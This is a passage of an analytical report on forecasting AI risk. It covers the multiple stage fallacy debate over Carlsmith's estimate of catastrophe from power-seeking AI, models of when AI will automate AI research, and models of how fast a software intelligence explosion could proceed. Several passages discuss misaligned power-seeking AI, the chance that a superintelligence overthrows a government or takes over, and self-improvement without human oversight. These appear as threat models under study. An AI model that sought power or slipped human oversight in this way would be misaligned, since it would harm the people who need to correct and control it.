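Yudkowsky believes that estimates built this way tend to be too low, and calls the mistake the multiple stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's description of three errors behind it. When people estimate the probability of a step, they don't fully assume that the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, and multiplying enough of these can make almost anything look unlikely.

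Yudkowsky's example of the first error was the statistician Nate Silver, who had split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, without updating it for the earlier wins. If Trump won the first few stages, he would have to be a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed.

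Soares applied the third error to Carlsmith. A person who is unsure about everything and gives 50% at each of $n$ steps will end up with

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected the number of steps. Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by restating the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence.

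He also restated the argument in positive terms, as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. Soares objected that this was still the same argument, because catastrophe required every step to happen and so a single failed step was enough for safety. Someone who gave each of the six steps a 50% probability would get a 63 in 64 chance of safety.

#### Replies to the objection

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the events aren't independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. But the product covers only one route to the outcome, so a forecaster must also add the probability of reaching it by other routes. For Carlsmith, these include companies releasing dangerous systems by accident and scientists building them out of curiosity. In the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubts that such routes make up more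 than about half of the risk from power-seeking AI. On that view, adding them would at most roughly double his 5% estimate.

Kaufman defended the method because Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work as a bad example. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and looked for alternative routes. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But businesses routinely split a sale into steps to predict how many visitors will buy something, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total. A commenter on the *Draft report* adds that good forecasters often break questions into steps too, although the longest chain they recalled using had four steps.

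Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims are true only if many things happen. For example, estimating the chance that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them requires multiplying the probabilities of the events. The steps should match the real structure of the problem. An underlying cause that would make several steps more likely together, such as a very fast takeoff or general government incompetence, should be a separate premise.

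The reviewers' answers suggest that the bias is real but too small to explain the main disagreement. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Both men knew about the fallacy and still got lower numbers when they multiplied six steps. The bias may be larger for people who haven't heard of it or who have no firm views. But Soares's 69% came from Carlsmith's own six steps and is nearly fourteen times Carlsmith's answer, so the number of steps can't explain that difference.

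### Restating the argument as conditions for success

Soares and Lifland both argue that safety, too, needs many things to go right. Lifland compares it to a board game in which players look for a "win condition", a position from which they can be fairly confident of winning. Asking whether a particular AI will take over makes it easy to forget how many companies and governments may be able to build one. If 20 of them can, and each independently has a 98% chance of never releasing a dangerous system, the chance that none of them ever does is only

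$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

Carlsmith agrees that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody will release such systems. But he thinks "winning" is too broad a target for his report, because people could also misuse well-aligned AI or end up with a mediocre future for other reasons.

Soares gives an example in which humanity needs three things to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain might assign these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares uses these numbers, which he doesn't endorse, to show that moderate-sounding estimates can produce pessimism as easily as optimism, depending on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires every step.

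Carlsmith's answer is that humanity might survive without all three. Let $s$ be the chance of survival when at least one is missing, and suppose that having all three guarantees it. The total is then

$$0.225 + 0.775s$$

The chance of survival is 22.5% if $s$ is zero and 61% if $s$ is 50%. Someone who accepted the sample figures would have to put $s$ at about 94% to agree with Carlsmith's original 95%. The list of conditions therefore shows how much his estimate relies on humanity coping when important things have gone badly, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

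If APS systems are feasible, people have strong reasons to build them, and aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, the figures in the table imply a chance of catastrophe of about 0.5% for the superforecasters, 6.5% for Aschenbrenner, 25% for Carlsmith, 68% for Lifland and 90% for Soares. People who agree that alignment is hard can therefore still disagree widely about how likely catastrophe is.

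Much of that depends on warning shots. Soares expects few useful ones, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. He also expects governments to waste any they get, and notes that they hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous even after Covid. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had turned many people against nuclear power. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in slightly supports Carlsmith's view, but both men think a real warning shot would require far more than a partial pause by one company.

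## Models of when AI will automate AI research

Carlsmith and his reviewers used judgement to estimate the probability that very capable AI would be feasible by 2070. A timeline model calculates such a probability from narrower assumptions, such as how quickly computing power will grow and how much AI speeds up programmers. People still have to choose those inputs, but a critic can change one and see how much the predicted date changes.

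An early and influential example was the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, and then when somebody could afford it. The median was around 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 two years later. The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo's group published in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, also estimates how much computation a milestone needs and when a company will have it, but it bases the amount on what AI systems can already do.

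### From assumptions to a probability

The model is built around effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm lets a company train an equally capable AI with a tenth of the hardware, the company's effective compute has risen tenfold. The model projects the growth of effective compute, including the extra growth from AI helping with the research, and estimates the level at which the Automated Coder arrives.

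Nobody knows the right value for each input, so the forecasters give ranges. The program picks a value from each range, simulates the future and records when the Automated Coder arrives, then repeats this many times. If the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 in 70% of the runs, the model's probability of arrival by that date is 70%.

The model gave that 70% with inputs from Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters. Halstead thought the model's results were too confident because the data behind the inputs was rough and the model might be missing something. He lowered the 70% to 60%, and the figure for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland also forecasts later dates than the model, partly because good training data may be harder to get than it assumes. The group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030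 looks more accurate.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give these dates for the Automated Coder after all such adjustments:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

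The three give nearly the same estimate of how soon the Automated Coder could arrive, but their dates in the last column are up to 40 years apart.

To allow for a deliberate slowdown, which these dates leave out, suppose you accept Halstead's 60% for January 2030 but see a 30% chance that companies or governments slow things down enough to push the milestone past that date. Your own probability should then be

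$$0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$$

or 42%.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The original version of the model relied on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used to estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, by early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months. The forecaster decides how long a horizon the Automated Coder would need and extends the trend until it reaches that length. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his four-month doubling time.

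Nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs to automate AI research, or whether any horizon is enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last, and METR found that this input alone could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049. The horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tests, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. The same AI could therefore have a horizon of a month on one type of work and less than a day on another.

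The second method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The forecasters guess a company's annual revenue when it reaches the Automated Coder, then work out when its AI would be capable enough to earn that. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, as well as on capability.

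The third method, which the forecasters now prefer, uses coding speedup. With a 2x speedup from AI, a company's programmers finish in one month what would have taken them two. The forecasters have a better idea of what speedup would mark the Automated Coder than of what time horizon or revenue would. They also expect speedup to grow at closer to a steady exponential rate, so it matters less whether doublings get faster. But speedup is harder to measure than a time horizon.

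With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods give about the same date, which he considers a reason for slightly more confidence. This agreement is weak evidence because he chose the inputs for all three, and AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The methods also share the rest of the model, so a mistake in its projection of computing power would affect all of them.

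### Working through the speedup method

A speedup of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the speedup minus one. If this doubles every $d$ months, going from a speedup of $u$ today to a threshold of $U$ takes

$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

months. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a speedup of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. The speedup minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens when one input changes.

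| Speedup today | Doubling time | Threshold | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 4.2 | 42 | early 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold affects the forecast least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the figure from the full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. Different estimates of today's speedup can shift the date by more than two and a half years, with all other assumptions held fixed.

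The 1.04x figure comes from a study METR published in February 2026, which found speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought these were too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The 4x figure is the average from an April survey of Anthropic staff, who probably overestimate the speedup. Anthropic also provided indirect evidence when it said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a speedup above 2x for researchers if the code is as good as it used to be, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

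The doubling time is just as uncertain. Anthropic's surveys show the speedup rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would be a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthens this to three and a half months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model. The surveys also aren't quite comparable, since the first figure is a median for some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think the doubling time is longer.

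One reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, that speeding up programmers doesn't show that AI could replace them. A calculator makes an accountant much faster but can't do the accountant's job. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Someone who doubts this could accept all the survey figures and still expect the Automated Coder to arrive much later.

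### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | somewhat after 2027 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first row is for harder milestones than the Automated Coder, so the delay during 2025 was larger than the table suggests. The scenario *AI 2027* is set in the single year its authors then thought most likely, but their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. Lifland told the podcast AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

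In 2025, the group's dates moved later, largely because it rebuilt its model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario did, in large part because it predicted less help from AI before that point. In 2026, the dates moved earlier because of new data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a faster trend in METR's revised tests and several new models that kept up with it. It also cites the annualized revenue of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which was more than $2.5 billion nine months after release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the move to earlier dates, as it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

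#### Grading *AI 2027*

The group also checks its scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, the estimate was 70–90%. The scenario has coding automated at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of the pace this would take

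$$\frac{1.75}{0.75} \approx 2.3$$

years, which gives a date in mid-2027. At 60% it would be early 2028.

A single grade doesn't show how much the predictions varied in accuracy. The speedup that AI gives to research, which matters most for this forecast, was much further behind than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speedup. The group's largest error was on public awareness of AI, which has no obvious bearing on when coding gets automated. The grade also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over individual predictions rather than categories would have raised it from 65% to 75% or 84%.

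### The November revision

In November the group moved its dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

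The group took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, because a company would have to prefer a staff of AI systems to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the authors urgently call for one.

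One of their methods kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding. In those, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But this method relies on fewer than 4% of the simulations, and the model that produced them had just made a bad prediction. The authors say they couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why it was wrong. Their simpler projections mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and these seem a better guide for now.

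METR's estimate is uncertain too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method, and falls to 1.4x if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

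*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Growth in computing power contributes part of the progress, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps 10x. Anthropic employees informally reported about 12x.

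Other forecasters also moved their dates. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. However, mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, and Redwood Research's figures suggest that AI is furthest ahead on easily checked work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

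### The case for later dates

Some modellers who accept that AI is improving quickly still expect the automation of research to take longer. In February, METR published a rival model with 8 inputs instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and it predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated by around 2032. A model with fewer inputs is easier to understand and less likely to fit noise, but it may leave out something important. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and they can't keep increasing that share so quickly once it is already large.

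#### Bottlenecks

A research project can go only as fast as its slowest necessary part. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the project would go ten times faster, and no improvement in the AI could speed it up further. In Jones's economic model of this idea (*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, 2025), the effect of AI depends on its share of the tasks, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Speedup figures from programmers cover only the part of the work where AI helps most.

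The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this view, because extra labour has already sped up progress without hitting this limit. Davidson still finds it plausible that the limit will matter later.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that extra labour explains the doubling. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the explanation, but did not rule out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In one model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times faster. Tadepalli expects growth in experimental compute to explain about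 as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does.

Tadepalli also thinks the speedups that Anthropic employees report are far too high. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model, the median answer was 40%, which Tadepalli converts to a speedup of about 1.3x. The speedup over having no AI must be larger, because the comparison is with an older model, but 1.3x is still far below 12x. If both figures are treated as coding speedups in November 2026, the speedup formula with Kokotajlo's other inputs gives arrival dates of May 2029 for 1.3x and March 2027 for 12x.

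#### Reliability

An AI that can do most of a programmer's tasks may still fail too often to work alone. If it succeeds at 80% of day-long tasks and its failures are independent, it will complete ten in a row only about 11% of the time. A human who checks each day's work can prevent most of the damage, so AI can be very useful while still being far too unreliable to qualify as the Automated Coder. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which helped produce the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. It cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who answered "Actually making it work" when asked in October 2025 what was holding back coding agents.

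Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, and recent doubts about them have tended to be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of events and found that most people, including Todd, had expected slower progress. But Redwood Research found that horizons are shorter on typical company tasks, which supports the view that test scores exaggerate how much work AI can take over.

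#### From coding to other work

Automating AI research might not quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. A company can generate millions of coding problems for its models to practice on, because it is easy to check whether code runs. Creating such problems for managing a hospital or negotiating a merger is much harder, because results take months to appear and people disagree about what counts as success. Tadepalli notes that METR's report only concerns AI research, so it provides no evidence on whether a shortage of data from other fields would hold AI back.

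The AI Futures Model treats AI that beats top experts at everything as a further stage of AI research, so any evidence of faster research also moves its forecast for that stage earlier. A forecaster who rejects this link can give an early date for the Automated Coder and a late date for AI that beats top experts. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* held roughly this view, with dates close to Lifland's but slightly earlier for the Automated Coder and later for AI that matches top experts at everything.

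## Models of how fast AI improves once research is automated

AI that can do AI research could improve itself in a loop, with better AI doing better research that produces still better AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI had not reached full recursive self-improvement by June 2026, and getting there was not inevitable.

AI progress won't necessarily speed up once research is automated. Each discovery makes the AIs doing the research more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next discovery takes more work. Researchers use takeoff models to estimate which effect is stronger.

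### The returns to research

In many of these models the answer depends on one number, $r$, which captures how steeply the returns to research diminish. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research input}}$$

Software efficiency doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability. If doubling the research input also doubles software efficiency, $r$ is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, $r$ is 2, and if it raises efficiency by 41%, $r$ is 0.5.

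A simplified example shows why 1 is the threshold. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research the chips can do. Divide the process into rounds. In each round the AIs do as much research as everyone had done in total before it, and they start using the improved software at the end. Each round then takes twice as much research as the last, but the AIs work $2^r$ times as fast. The length of a round, compared with the one before, is

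$$\frac{2}{2^r} = 2^{1-r}$$

Rounds get shorter if $r$ is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The table shows five rounds for each case, with a first round of six months.

| Round | Length if r = 1.5 | Efficiency gain so far | Length if r = 0.5 | Efficiency gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2.8x | 6 months | 1.4x |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8x | 8.5 months | 2x |
| 3 | 3 months | 23x | 12 months | 2.8x |
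| 4 | 2.1 months | 64x | 17 months | 4x |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 181x | 24 months | 5.7x |

After 17 months, software is 181 times as efficient in the first case and about twice as efficient in the second. The first case is called a software-only intelligence explosion because it needs no extra hardware. If its pattern never changed, infinitely many rounds would fit into 21 months, which is impossible, so $r$ has to fall below 1 at some point as the software approaches its limits. The size of the explosion depends on how far away those limits are.

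### Estimates of r

To estimate $r$, researchers need to know how fast software has been improving, but they disagree widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. An older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, was about threefold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold, using models from 2023 to 2025. This last estimate measures the fall in compute that later developers needed to match a capability somebody had already reached, which is probably easier than reaching it first.

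If research input quadrupled every year (two doublings), a sixfold gain in efficiency (about 2.6 doublings) would give an $r$ of 1.3. The older estimate of the gain would give 0.8, and MIRI's would give 2 to 3. The growth in input is also uncertain, and if it were tenfold a year, the sixfold gain would give an $r$ of 0.8. Reasonable readings of the same history therefore put $r$ on both sides of the threshold.

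Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought allowed for this in their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated $r$ at about 1.2 when AI first automates research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their central estimate slightly favours an explosion.

### How long takeoff might last

Eli Lifland told AXRP that the scenario *AI 2027* takes about a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecasts pointed to a slower takeoff. His median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and he gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. Going from the first to the second would therefore take 13 months, about as long as the scenario takes to get all the way to superintelligence. This comparison is rough, because the gap between two medians isn't the same as the median gap.

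#### The August change to the AI Futures Model

Until August, companies in the AI Futures Model benefited from better software as soon as researchers discovered it. In practice, a company often has to train a new AI system before it can benefit from a discovery. The model now simulates the leading company's training runs, which makes its predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

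In the earlier example with $r = 1.5$, if every round ended with three months of training and research waited for it, five rounds would take 32 months instead of 17. In the fifth round, training would take twice as long as the research. Even if the research took no time, five rounds would take 15 months. This probably overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working while a model trains, companies can choose shorter runs, and some discoveries, such as cheaper ways to run an existing model, need no retraining.

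Brendan Halstead took the omission as a sign that the model might be missing other delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. He also shortened the longest takeoffs by imposing a maximum of two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production. Lifland made takeoff faster for the same reason.

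#### Forethought's forecast

Davidson and Houlden measured takeoff by how much progress at the ordinary pace would fit into a year. Assuming that AI has fully automated AI research, they estimated a probability of about 60% that software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten. Even the smaller speed-up would alarm anyone trying to keep safety work up to date.

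#### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to help run Epoch AI, is one of the best-known sceptics of a fast takeoff. He debated Kokotajlo in November 2026 on the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the debate itself, Erdil gave 10–20% for the next three years, which is slightly lower and covers a slightly longer period.

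Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a software-only explosion. He described this as a loop that runs for many orders of magnitude and might produce ten years of progress in six months, and said the evidence wasn't strong enough to give it a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and more likely than not that progress will then accelerate a lot.

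This disagreement alone could lead to very different forecasts. In a hypothetical example, Kokotajlo and Erdil both give a 75% chance that AI automates research before 2029. If Kokotajlo then gives a 75% chance that an intelligence explosion follows and Erdil gives 25%, their probabilities of both events happening are 56% and 19%.

Erdil's figure is less of an outlier than it looks, because Forethought's 20% probability of ten years of progress in under a year is conditional on full automation. Someone who accepted that estimate and saw an even chance of full automation before 2029 would put the probability of an explosion of that size beginning by then at about 10%, the bottom of Erdil's range. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed much more than expected. Both thought that their probabilities were not hugely different and that even the lower one warranted a serious plan.

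Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation with it, his 20% chance of one leaves 30% for 2029 to 2040 and 50% for later. His estimates have moved much earlier. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, his median was 40 years for AI able to do 99% of the jobs that people can do fully remotely, compared with 13 years for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. In a later interview with Patel, Erdil still expected AGI to take another three decades.

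Paul Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. He told Patel in November that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of having, within a year, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. His estimate for a takeover in the same year is lower, "more like a 10% risk", partly because an AI able to overthrow a government might not try.

### The dispute over computing power

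Chips take years to plan and build, so during a fast takeoff a company would have to work with roughly the hardware it already had. According to a commenter on *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), Erdil has argued that growth in computing power drives progress in algorithms. If so, any number of automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of discoveries.

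*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a model along these lines, in which spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. The model's assumptions rule out a software-only explosion, so it can be used to estimate what a compute slowdown would do if Erdil is right, but not as evidence that he is.

#### Algorithms that need scale

Stronger evidence comes from algorithms that only help much in large training runs. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones as a key crux. The best-known case is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments in which the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, in training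 runs of around $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations and 28 times as efficient at $10^{17}$. The researchers extrapolated this to about 91 times at the scale of the 2017 models that introduced the transformer. Much of the gain that seems to come from the discovery itself therefore came from later running the transformer on bigger computers.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress at a small, fixed scale. They trained models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025, using at most $10^{19}$ operations. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44x, or 1.9x a year, far below Epoch AI's sixfold. With research input quadrupling every year, that would put $r$ at about 0.5. But the test leaves out companies'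 secret methods and everything they do after the first stage of training, so it must miss a good deal of progress.

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make $r$ look too high but thinks the error is small. He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the new model, so the apparent gain in efficiency is

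$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 3.3$$

To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 methods with 2025's compute. If the old methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to match the resulting model, the true gain is 2.5x.

That correction would lower an $r$ of 1.2 to about 0.9, too low to sustain an explosion, because a 2.5x gain is only about three-quarters as many doublings as a 3.3x gain. Davidson replies that companies probably measure their progress every few months. Their training runs grow much less in that time than in a year, so the correction would be smaller. His reply depends on a guess about what companies do in private, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

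#### How much can researchers discover with little compute?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past discoveries and estimates how much compute each needed. Half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. A company with a fixed but enormous stock of chips could therefore run many useful experiments.

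A count like this gives every discovery equal weight. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that the advances that depend on compute often improve capability the most, while the others also help small models. If the half that researchers could have found with little compute brought much less than half of the progress, compute would limit progress more than the count suggests.

#### Kaplan's figures

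In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation they used.

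This supports the view that better software can improve AI a lot without much more hardware. But the compute used in a final training run doesn't include the compute used in the experiments that produced the algorithms, which may have been far greater. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. All of these statements are consistent with Erdil's claim that compute produces the better algorithms.

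Kaplan's data also show why software progress is hard to quantify. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning after pretraining can produce gains like these, which pretraining loss does not measure. By contrast, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no equivalent acceleration in capabilities. Calculating $r$ from OpenAI's loss would therefore give a much higher number than calculating it from the company's test scores.

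### Slow experiments and tasks that are hard to automate

Some experiments take weeks because a model has to train that long, and faster thinking doesn't shorten them. Automated researchers could still speed up progress by running smaller experiments, choosing them better, stopping failures early, and planning the next experiments while the current ones run. But a company that relied on small experiments would be more likely to miss algorithms that only work well at large scale.

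Human work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up coding can also limit the pace of research. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The usual reply is that AI will take over the reviewing too, and then the other slow tasks. AI will probably be able to do this, but a company might choose not to allow it. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If companies require human oversight for safety, takeoff will be slower than the models predict, because the AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

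Current AI systems also learn poorly from experience on the job. Patel argued for a year and a half that this makes them less productive, and still does in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), although he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses, including AI's need for huge amounts of data, to disappear once research accelerates. His view assumes that AI can speed up research dramatically despite these weaknesses. If AI has to learn as efficiently as people before it can automate research, human researchers would have to solve that problem first, which could delay the acceleration.

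### Signs of a feedback loop so far

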